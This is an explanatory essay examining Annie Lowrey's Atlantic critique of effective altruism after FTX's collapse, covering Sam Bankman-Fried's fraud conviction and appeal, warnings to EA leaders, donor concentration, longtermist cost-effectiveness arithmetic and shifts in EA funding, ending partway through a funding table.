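# Annie Lowrey's Atlantic Essay on Effective Altruism After the Collapse of FTX

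## The essay and the collapse that prompted it

"Effective Altruism Committed the Sin It Was Supposed to Correct" is an essay by the American journalist Annie Lowrey. The Atlantic published it on 17 November 2022, six days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Effective altruism (EA) is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and the community built around that project. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the community's biggest funders and its public face. Prompted by his fall, Lowrey (2022) argued that EA had developed the same fault it had set out to correct in philanthropy. She wanted to keep EA's way of correcting that fault but not the community.

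### Effective altruism before FTX

EA takes its moral starting point from "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a person in a rich country who can save a child abroad with a comparably small sacrifice has the same duty.

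The passer-by can see whether the child is out of the water, but a donor usually can't see whether a gift has helped, and some charities save far more lives per dollar than others. To address this problem, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces the movement to that group and to 80,000 Hours, which started two years later to work out which careers do the most good (the name is roughly the number of hours in a working life). *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes EA as an application of consequentialism, the moral theory that only results make an act right or wrong. It also notes that EA, unlike most philanthropy, counted animals among the recipients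 of charity from the outset.

One career path that EA encouraged was earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried was its most famous example. He was a junior at MIT when MacAskill pitched the idea to him, according to GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, a commentary on the site of a Georgetown University institute. He went into securities trading on MacAskill's advice, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later started FTX.

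By 2022 Bankman-Fried was giving on a scale that few others in the movement could match. A month before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described him as one of the richest crypto executives in the world, who planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. According to the article, he had founded FTX expressly to build a fortune and give away 99% of it. Some of the money went through the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker where MacAskill and other prominent effective altruists worked. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

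### How FTX failed

Bankman-Fried ran two companies. Alameda Research, which he led from 2017 to 2021, was a trading firm that bet on cryptocurrencies. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money or coins to trade with one another. An exchange of this kind is supposed to hold what its customers deposit, so that it can return everything even if they all withdraw.

Bankman-Fried had been passing FTX customers' deposits to Alameda, which had become FTX's largest customer and its main market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade). In 2022 interest rates rose and the crypto market crashed. Alameda's net asset value fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's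 balance sheet consisted of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned by then.

### Two headlines for one text

Lowrey writes about economics for The Atlantic and has covered the crypto crash there. Her 2018 book *Give People Money* argues for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Cash transfers to poor households are among the interventions that EA's charity evaluators have studied most closely, so she was already familiar with this way of thinking about poverty.

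Her essay also ran in syndication under the headline "Don't let crypto bros undermine effective altruism". The Atlantic's headline presents EA as the offender, while the syndicated one presents it as needing protection from people like Bankman-Fried. Each fits about half of what Lowrey wrote, because she thinks the movement went wrong but also that something in it deserves rescue.

### The argument

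Lowrey opens with three questions that the collapse had raised. She asks why Bankman-Fried had received such fawning press, whether his customers would get their crypto back, and whether rich American philanthropists should spend their money on buildings at their old universities, on mosquito nets far away, or on preventing global catastrophes in the distant future. She introduces the last question with "Oh, and", as if it were an afterthought, but it is the one she pursues. Its three options also preview the rest of the essay. The university building represents philanthropy as it was, the mosquito net what EA did well, and the distant catastrophe where she thinks the movement ended up.

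Lowrey starts by praising EA's practice of studying charities, working out which do the most good, and sending money to them. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities by estimated good done per dollar, is the standard example. She calls this practice "financially maximalist and rigorously data-driven philanthropy" and wants more of it.

Ranking charities by measured results was supposed to curb donor vanity. Rich people have tended to give to what pleases or flatters them, and charity ordinarily has nothing to stop them, as the loss of customers might stop a company from selling a useless product. A donor who pays for a useless building still gets a plaque, and the people whom the same money might have kept alive are in no position to object. A donor who accepts the ranking has to give where the need is, whatever his own tastes.

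Lowrey then turns to the people who do the ranking. She writes that EA has become an influential subculture in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members call themselves effective altruists the way others call themselves leftists or psychonauts. A procedure for comparing charities has become an identity, and the group that shares it is insular. It has also shifted its attention toward longtermism and preventing existential risks, those that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Money and talent that might have helped people who are poor or sick today instead go toward preventing dangers that may never arise.

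The "sin" in the headline has two parts. The first is the vanity of donors who answer to nobody, fund whatever interests them and take credit for their generosity. The second is the resulting neglect of real problems that are killing people now. Lowrey argues that EA existed to correct both faults in traditional philanthropy and then committed them itself.

The definition does not include fraud. If Bankman-Fried had stolen every dollar and spent it all on mosquito nets, he would have wronged his customers terribly, but he would not have neglected real need, and arguably he would not have shown much vanity. An entirely honest billionaire who funds speculative projects because they are fun to think about, while cheap and proven ways of saving lives go unfunded, fully commits the sin Lowrey describes. The collapse of FTX therefore prompted her argument but is fairly weak evidence for it. It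 showed that the movement had trusted the wrong man, but whether the movement had also picked the wrong causes is a separate question. Lowrey's case would have been about as strong, or as weak, a month before the collapse.

Dependence on billionaires is closer to a precondition for the vanity half of Lowrey's thesis than to the thesis itself, though readers often confuse the two. If a movement relies on a handful of very rich people, their interests can set its priorities, and nobody inside it is well placed to refuse them. Effective altruism did rely on such donors. Lowrey notes that when Bankman-Fried fell, many charities lost large donations they had been expecting. But a movement could depend on a billionaire who followed the evidence, and Lowrey would then have much less to criticize.

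Lowrey proposes separating the method of data-driven giving from the EA movement, meaning the community, culture and donors that promote the method under that name. She writes that separating them "would benefit everyone on the planet."

### What she argues and what she asserts

Lowrey supports some of these claims and only asserts others. Her distinction between method and movement is logically sound, since anyone can compare how much two charities spend to save a life without joining the movement or adopting its label. She also gives reasons to treat Bankman-Fried as more than a bystander, because he was among EA's largest financial supporters and promoted it heavily in the media.

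Lowrey's claim of a benefit to everyone on the planet is a forecast. It comes true only if the method survives after the people who now do most of the estimating, and much of the giving, have lost the community that recruited them. Her description of the movement as insular may well be accurate, but a close-knit group does not necessarily pick worse charities than a loose one, and showing that it does would take evidence about the charities. She also finds a rich irony in a movement against poverty that urged its members to get as wealthy as possible, but earning to give involves no contradiction as long as the money reaches the poor.

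The weakest part of the argument is the word "neglect". Work on far-off catastrophes neglects real problems only if those catastrophes are less real or less pressing than malaria, which longtermists deny. They hold that future people count as much as anyone alive, and that there could be a great many of them. One can reject that view for good reasons, but calling the shift a sin assumes the view is wrong, and a longtermist reader will want to see the reasons first.

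Lowrey also reports a harsher accusation made that week. She quotes the CoinDesk columnist David Z. Morris, who argued that EA "posits that making money by (almost) any means necessary is OK", and notes that people all over the internet were echoing the sentiment. If Morris is right, EA's ideas helped make the fraud seem acceptable. Lowrey's own criticism doesn't depend on his being right, because it is about how the movement spent its money, not how Bankman-Fried got it.

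### What the courts found

Nobody had yet charged Bankman-Fried when the essay appeared. Lowrey wrote that he had been "seemingly running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme from a penthouse in the Bahamas". Prosecutors indicted him the following month, and in November 2023 a New York jury found him guilty on all seven counts. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) lists the charges as wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

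Lowrey was right that there had been a fraud and right about its size, but wrong about what kind it was. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profits. There is little or no real business, and losses are certain from the start because the payments stop when the new money does. FTX was a working exchange on which people really traded. The prosecution proved misappropriation, in that Bankman-Fried obtained money by promising to keep it safe, then took it for other uses. The appeals court wrote that he treated FTX as his "own personal piggy bank", with customer funds going to real estate, political contributions and investments, as quoted in WSB-TV's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. He falsified business records to hide the transfers.

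FTX's fraud looks like a Ponzi scheme from outside, because both can run for years as long as most people leave their money in. But a collapsed Ponzi scheme usually has little left to distribute, while FTX's bankruptcy estate owned assets that Bankman-Fried had bought with other people's money, and some of those rose in value.

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly kept him from showing the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would be repaid in full in time. On 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit Court of Appeals in Manhattan rejected the argument and upheld both the conviction and the forfeiture. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court as writing that customers were victims of fraud "as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, however sincerely he meant to return it. The judges relied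 on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision which held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money commits fraud, even if he does not want the victim to end up poorer.

Lowrey asked whether customers would get their crypto back, and they fared better than almost anyone expected in November 2022. At sentencing, Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. FTX's investments rose in value after the collapse, above all its stake in the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, and the proceeds substantially helped to fund repayment, as the technology writer Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. But the bankruptcy court fixed each claim at the dollar value of the customer's holdings on the day FTX filed, close to the bottom of the market. Someone with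 one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim to its November 2022 price, although a bitcoin was worth several times as much when the payments went out in 2025.

This is why people can still disagree about whether the customers lost anything. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Fisher, a veteran Supreme Court attorney, telling CNN that they had not. He has a case if losses are measured in dollars as of the bankruptcy date, but not if they are measured in coins, and Kaplan had already refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for whatever his victims might recover. In September 2026 Bankman-Fried took the same point about the excluded evidence to the Supreme Court and also argued that the forfeiture is an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, though of a type that takes effect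 only after he has served his sentence.

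## Whether effective altruism repeated the faults of rich donors

Lowrey doesn't set out the vanity half of her charge step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. Big donors ordinarily give to please or flatter themselves.
2. EA urged people to get rich so that they could give.
3. Someone who followed that advice became a donor whom nobody could check.
4. So EA repeated the fault of ordinary big donors.

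The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument starts with vanity and ends with a lack of checks. Either fault can exist without the other. A vain donor can have a strict board, for example. The argument works better if Lowrey's real complaint about ordinary philanthropy is that nobody can stop the donor, and vanity is one of the problems that result.

Lowrey's picture of how rich donors usually give is a fair generalization with large exceptions. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) draws the same picture when he contrasts new technology donors with people who pay to rename hospital wings. But Rockefeller and Carnegie set up institutions to attack the root causes of social problems, and the Gates Foundation started with global health and poverty, as Pollard (2026) notes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even these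 donors decided for themselves what to fund.

### Earning to give

Someone who works at a charity contributes one person's work. If the same person can earn several times as much in finance, live on a fraction of it and donate the rest, the donations can pay for several charity workers. MacAskill made this argument to Bankman-Fried in 2013.

Lowrey's claim that EA urged people to get rich is true, but it understates the movement's part in Bankman-Fried's case. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation from March 2023, describes Alameda as an EA project from its launch in 2017. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Two EA donors put up the first capital. Luke Ding invested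 $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

Most people value a second billion dollars far less than the first, so they won't stake a fortune on a coin toss. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022) reports that Bankman-Fried said this didn't hold for someone earning on behalf of others, because each extra dollar does as much good as the last. On that assumption, a donor with $1 billion should stake it all on a coin toss that pays $2.1 billion or nothing, since the average outcome is $1.05 billion, and then stake everything again. After ten tosses, the average outcome is about $1.63 billion, but the chance that he has any money left is less than one in a thousand.

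EA's own analysts had reason to doubt the assumption. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), from the careers group 80,000 Hours, estimated that money for EA causes had grown faster than the number of people committed to them. The movement was short of people who could think of good ways to spend large sums. If so, an extra billion dollars would probably have done less good than the previous billion.

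Reckless betting with one's own money is still not fraud, and encouraging people to earn money to give away does not condone stealing it, just as advising a student to go into medicine does not condone malpractice. Within days of the collapse, MacAskill wrote that if FTX's leaders had deceived people, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community." MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) also cites earlier EA writing against the idea that ends justify means, including passages in his own book, so he did not invent the objection to protect his reputation.

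Critics respond by pointing to what the movement did once the money arrived. Lewis-Kraus argues that EA's leaders had every incentive to look the other way. He thinks that by doing so they let Bankman-Fried know they wouldn't worry much about his conduct as long as his ideals and his money suited them. Whether that is fair depends on what the leaders had heard about his conduct.

### What EA leaders heard about Bankman-Fried

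Alameda nearly broke apart in April 2018. Four executives offered Bankman-Fried a buyout if he would resign as chief executive. They had prepared a document in which they accused him of misreporting numbers and warned, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, and the four left along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In an email that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, and CEA did not answer TIME's questions about why. Semafor had already reported on early concerns about him in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam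 Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*, published the week after the bankruptcy.

Another warning came in July 2022, four months before the collapse, in a private chat channel for senior EA figures. A member passed on a remark from someone in government who had been investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime and was surprised to discover his ties to EA. The member added that Bankman-Fried had a reputation in some circles for regularly breaking laws to make money. Lewis-Kraus could not confirm that a federal investigation existed at the time. One participant recalled "surprisingly little engagement" with the message. The next day MacAskill proposed that Bankman-Fried moderate a discussion that might include Barack Obama. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus he didn't recall seeing the warnings.

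None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 warned of a specific crime. FTX didn't open until the spring of 2019, and a former Alameda employee who answered TIME in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* points out that staff who had already left could not have known first-hand what FTX did with deposits. But they had seen something similar on a smaller scale. Naia Bouscal, an early Alameda engineer, told TIME that "it was all one pool," because Bankman-Fried did not separate the firm's own capital from its trading capital.

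That was too little to predict an $8 billion theft, but enough to make a careful person hesitate before recommending Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill did recommend him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men. Musk asked by text whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" MacAskill explains in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment and that he only wanted to let the two men talk. This explains the introduction better than it explains why he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

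### What the inquiries covered

Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, as Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Halperin (2023), writing for Mintz, added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at his trial that only the four of them knew.

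Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of what people had told the investigators. Mintz had also strongly opposed MacAskill publishing his own account during the investigation, saying he might influence other witnesses.

The Charity Commission, the British charity regulator, held a separate inquiry into the group's UK arm. It found no improper conduct by the trustees and no evidence that they had mismanaged conflicts of interest (Charity Commission, 2024). But the charity had no formal process for identifying such conflicts. Two trustees had connections with the FTX Foundation, and it wasn't always clear whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation.

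Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of the US arm, thought all this was too narrow. In her *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that some EA leaders ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and later showed no interest in investigating. She wanted an outside inquiry with public results. That July, *We need an independent investigation* (2024) repeated the demand and listed discrepancies between what leaders had said and what the press had reported. Three months later, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) conceded that the organization had made mistakes that hurt the community, but noted that many kinds of mistakes fall short of complicity.

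One reader answered Kagan that an inquiry into who heard which rumors would teach EA very little, because rumors are a poor way to detect fraud. No one would trust a bank that relied mainly on its executives hearing gossip. He would rather see companies founded to earn money for charity adopt some of the controls that the law requires of public companies. Another reader objected that former colleagues who describe dishonesty they saw themselves are not spreading rumors. Both arguments have merit, but they don't do much to defend EA's leaders. If word of mouth can't catch a dishonest donor, the movement needed another way to check its largest donors, and it had very little in place.

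### A university gym and the Future Fund

An alumnus might give his university $50 million for a gym because he used to row or wants his name over the door. The university may persuade him to accept a better site, but he still chooses the cause.

At the Future Fund, by contrast, Bankman-Fried set the general focus on the long-run future, and Beckstead and his colleagues looked for the grants that would do the most good within it. A grant for research on the risks of AI doesn't put a donor's name on a building. Even if Beckstead's team chose badly, it doesn't follow that they chose grants to flatter the donor.

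Vanity did play a part, but mostly in how Bankman-Fried was promoted, and there is little sign that it decided which projects got grants. FTX ran advertisements with his photograph and a line about making "the biggest global impact for good". EA's leaders repeated stories about his old Toyota Corolla and his nine roommates, but left out the $40 million penthouse they all shared. A senior member of the movement told Lewis-Kraus, "We let people believe he was a saint." Bankman-Fried's giving therefore earned him a reputation, which is more useful than a plaque to someone who wants strangers to deposit money with him.

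The alumnus comes off better on accountability. Trustees, professors and students can all complain about the gym, and a university with tuition fees and thousands of other donors can afford to turn him down, though the people abroad whom the money could have saved can't complain to anyone. Groups that applied to the Future Fund had fewer alternatives. The fund gave more than $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill, who was also one of its unpaid advisers. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then a doctoral student at Oxford, had proposed whistleblower protection and more democratic control of EA. She told Lewis-Kraus she thought such protection, or less reliance on a few central donors, would have made the crash less likely.

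University fundraising offices are supposed to ask where donations come from, but they often don't press donors hard. The Future Fund's grantees relied on a private company's word, as did FTX's venture capital investors, who had more reason to look at the accounts and also missed the fraud. Effective Ventures made its checks on donors more rigorous only after the collapse. Lewis-Kraus concludes that EA's leaders behaved more or less normally, and that the trouble was their belief that they were exceptional.

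In this comparison, the fund did fairly well at keeping the donor's ego out of the choice of grants. It did no better than the university, and probably worse, at giving anyone the power to refuse the donor. Lowrey's criticism holds up if it is about accountability, but a charge of vanity fits the gym much better than the fund.

### The $46 billion and the $160 million

The lack of checks mattered more because so few people held the money. The figure of $46 billion committed to EA comes from 80,000 Hours, which published it in July 2021 and warned that it "could easily be off by $10 billion". The author had added up, largely off the top of his head, what various people seemed likely to give over their lifetimes.

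About $22.5 billion of the total was 90% of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, nearly all of it to Bankman-Fried. Together, these two sources made up 85% of the total. The rest was from everyone else, including GiveWell's other donors and the thousands of people who had pledged a tenth of their income.

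Charities had received very little of this $46 billion. By the same estimate, actual giving was around $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total, and the FTX founders had given only millions a year. When FTX failed, $16.5 billion, or 36% of the total, disappeared. The loss was larger at early 2022 prices, when one estimate put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $26 billion. EA groups had never had that money, but they lost grants they were counting on, and some also had to return money they had already received and perhaps spent.

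Even without fraud, FTX could have failed in 2022 and left the same charities short of money. 80,000 Hours had cautioned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it.

The usual figure for the Future Fund's giving is TIME's, more than $160 million to EA causes in less than nine months. Other reported sums cover only parts of this. Lewis-Kraus counted more than $28 million promised to EA's central institutions by early summer 2022. Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation that year. The Charity Commission put the UK arm's receipts at over £3 million. These sums are consistent with the $160 million but don't confirm it. That total may include promises as well as payments, since some charities were still counting on promised grants when FTX failed. Either way, it is about 1% of the $16.5 billion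 and about a sixth of the $1 billion that Bankman-Fried had talked of giving away in 2022.

### Anthropic's money

A much larger fortune has since come from Anthropic, whose shares helped to repay FTX's customers. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard puts at $112 billion at the listing price. That is more than twice what 80,000 Hours once counted for all of EA. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund that it will own outright.

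Anthropic's 5,300 employees may add a good deal in donations. The company matches their gifts of shares, and it matched those of some early hires at three to one. About half the staff take part, according to Olson. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Not all of this will go to EA causes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, have distanced themselves from the movement, though Dario has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. At least one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings program for children. But many of the staff have ties to EA, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that EA will have an outsized influence on where their money goes.

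Some of the likely recipients are supposed to monitor AI companies, including Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A group that depends on donations from Anthropic employees might comply with that rule and still hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt the company's share price. Donors could create this pressure without threats, just by preferring groups whose work they find reasonable, and people who build AI for a living may not find it reasonable to stop building it.

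Recipients have dealt with this in different ways. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Some evidence supports this. Effective Ventures decided to split its projects into independent organizations, and Coefficient Giving has publicly asked other donors to fund AI safety and correct Coefficient's blind spots. The new money is also sounder than Bankman-Fried's. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit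 and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the company later failed.

Relying on thousands of donors instead of one greatly reduces the risk from fraud by a donor, but it does little to reduce the risk from a fall in a stock they all hold. In 2021, 80,000 Hours advised individual donors to buy investments that didn't rise and fall with Facebook and FTX, because the movement already depended so heavily on both. A charity that raises its budget from several hundred Anthropic employees has the same problem, and it will need donors who made their money elsewhere.

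## Whether concern for the far future displaced present needs

Lowrey also charges effective altruism with neglecting present needs. In her account, the movement began with poverty and disease, then shifted its attention and money to remote dangers. MIT Technology Review had made much the same complaint a month before FTX failed, quoting Bankman-Fried's reason for putting long-run causes first: "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." The charge holds only if the money did move and moving it was a mistake.

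### The longtermist argument

Longtermists count future people equally, and humanity could last so long that the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. Making human extinction even slightly less likely would therefore have an enormous expected benefit, which could exceed that of spending the same money on fighting malaria.

Lowrey partly agrees. She thinks that people underrate the future, and that earlier spending on pandemics and climate change would have been worthwhile. A comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, breaks down the roughly $97 million that the Future Fund had by then granted to long-run causes. Biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics, received $30 million, the most of any category. AI received $20 million, and much of the rest went to vaguer aims such as "empowering exceptional people". The fund's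 biggest long-run cause was therefore close to one that Lowrey thinks the world should have funded sooner.

Her examples don't establish longtermism, though. A government that had prepared in 2010 for a pandemic would have saved its own citizens' lives ten years later, so it could have justified the preparation without considering people in the distant future.

### What $160 million would have to achieve

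GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that saving a life costs between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. At $5,000 per life, the roughly $160 million the Future Fund gave away would have saved about 32,000 lives.

Now suppose the same money went toward preventing extinction, and count only the 8 billion people already alive. To save 32,000 of them in expectation, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 4 in a million:

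- $160 million ÷ $5,000 per life = 32,000 lives
- 8 billion people × 4 in a million = 32,000 lives

This calculation leaves out future people, so even someone who gives future generations no weight should prefer the extinction work if it cuts the risk by more than about 4 in a million. If extinction would also prevent 10 trillion future lives, counting them lowers that threshold to about 3 in a billion.

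The comparison slightly favors extinction work because it counts lives instead of years. A small child who survives malaria may have sixty years ahead, more than the average person alive today, so counting years would raise the bar somewhat. Timing matters more, because if the catastrophe would come in 2150, almost none of today's 8 billion people would live to see it, and the argument would have to include the unborn after all. But if donors use up the cheapest ways of saving lives and the price reaches $15,000 per life, the bar falls to about 1.3 in a million.

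Some critics of longtermism dispute its estimates of how many people will live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed in Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, thinks that longtermists overestimate the importance of existential risk, partly because of how they treat population dynamics. Estimates of trillions of future people often assume that humanity will grow to fill the space available, but birth rates are falling in much of the world. This is a good objection to the 3 in a billion figure, but it doesn't affect the 4 in a million figure.

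It is harder to know whether any grant achieves such a reduction. Researchers can give nets to some villages and not others and count the deaths. They can't run a trial like that for extinction, so they have to multiply guesses. Say there is a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone within a few decades, a 1% chance that safety research as a whole would prevent it, and that $160 million buys 4% of the research. The product is exactly 4 in a million. Each guess looks modest, but if one of them is ten times too high, the nets save ten times as many lives as the research. Safety research could even increase the risk, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner.

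GiveWell's estimates also involve guesswork, but they start from trials and are unlikely to be off by a factor of a thousand, whereas estimates of extinction risk easily could be. A donor can prefer bed nets for this reason without ignoring the future. Accepting the guesses about extinction risk doesn't mean neglecting the present either, because extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today.

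### Cowen's inference

If the case depends on guesses, it matters how good the guessers are. The economist Tyler Cowen (2022), in *A simple point about existential risk*, used the collapse of FTX to argue that they might not be very good. Lowrey takes up his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People associated with the Future Fund were as close to it as anyone could be.
2. Hardly any of them saw that the fund itself was in danger.
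3. Threats to humanity involve far more complex and more distant systems.
4. People who miss a simple threat nearby will probably do no better with a complex one far away.
5. So their forecasts of existential risk deserve doubt.

Cowen wrote "hardly anyone", which Lowrey changed to "nobody". Cowen's wording is safer, since several people had warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried's honesty. He also wrote that if someone's first response to the FTX debacle is to condemn EA more strongly, "that is a kind of red flag for your thought processes." He thought the days after a scandal were a bad time to settle the question, but he wasn't defending the movement. In another post that month, he listed EA among the things whose status FTX had lowered.

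Effective altruists replied that the argument conflates two meanings of "existential risk". Judging whether a crypto exchange will fail takes knowledge of its accounts and its founder, while judging whether an engineered virus could kill everyone takes biology, so someone can be bad at the first and good at the second. The reply is fair, but carelessness in one subject can carry over to another. If a statistician makes elementary errors in one paper, readers have some reason to check the next.

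They also replied that nobody at the fund had ever asked how likely FTX was to collapse, so nobody had studied it and judged the risk low. On this view, the lesson is that humanity may face a danger nobody has identified, and longtermists had already allowed for that. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century. That is a large allowance, and a reduction of 4 in a million would remove only about one part in 8,000 of it. But estimating the risk from unknown dangers doesn't help anyone find them, and people whose job is to look for dangers are seriously at fault if they don't.

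*Doing EA Better*, a long critique from inside the movement, quotes Cowen and blames the blind spot on a community that is too uniform, hierarchical and insular. Critics in the same camp added that EA could have mapped its exposure to FTX without predicting any fraud. One way is to start from the bad outcome, here the loss of the money, and work backward through its possible causes. This would have been quick because more than a third of the movement's expected money was in one crypto company. 80,000 Hours had already done part of this exercise when it warned that FTX could lose most of its value.

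The rejoinder is convincing about management. Cowen's inference is weaker as an argument against spending on extinction risk, because it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. The people around the Future Fund underestimated a danger, and if they make the same mistake about humanity, extinction is more likely than they think. Cowen preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions, but a longtermist could agree and still fund institutions that work on pandemics and AI.

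### Where the money went

Effective altruists' attention did shift. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of the community. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them. Funding is a separate question, and a cause's share of it can fall while the amount grows. If a cause receives $60 million out of $100 million one year and $100 million out of $250 million a few years later, its share falls from 60% to 40%, but it receives $40 million more.

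When Lowrey wrote, most recorded EA funding had gone to global health. *Historical EA funding data* counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for that cause. Global health received around $400 million in 2021, while all long-run causes were projected to receive about $200 million in 2022, counting Future Fund grants. The evidence of neglect was stronger for animal welfare, which was projected to receive about 5% of EA funding in 2022, its smallest share since 2015. Some of that drop, however, came from large multi-year grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2021.

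Funding for all three causes then fell. A commenter on the tally's sequel, *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025), found that from 2022 to 2024 funding fell 9% for global health, 13% for long-run risks and 23% for animals. The end of the Future Fund probably explains much of the drop in long-run funding. Jacco at first thought that AI was drawing money away from global health in 2025, but withdrew some of the early conclusions after adding missing data.

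The best evidence for Lowrey's view comes from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest, and most of it postdates her essay. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, its largest such support so far, according to *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023). In October 2023 it promised another $300 million, but this time spread over three years, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Its support for GiveWell's charities therefore fell in dollars, then stayed flat while its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

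The pattern looks different when everyone else is included. *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?* (Todd, 2021) gives a rough estimate for 2019, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives one for 2025.

| | Global health | Long-run or catastrophic risks | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, all EA funding (Todd) | 44% | 20% | 13% |
| 2025, all EA funding (Moore) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
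| 2025, Coefficient Giving alone (Moore) | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| 2025, everyone else (Moore) | 70% | 10% | 5% |

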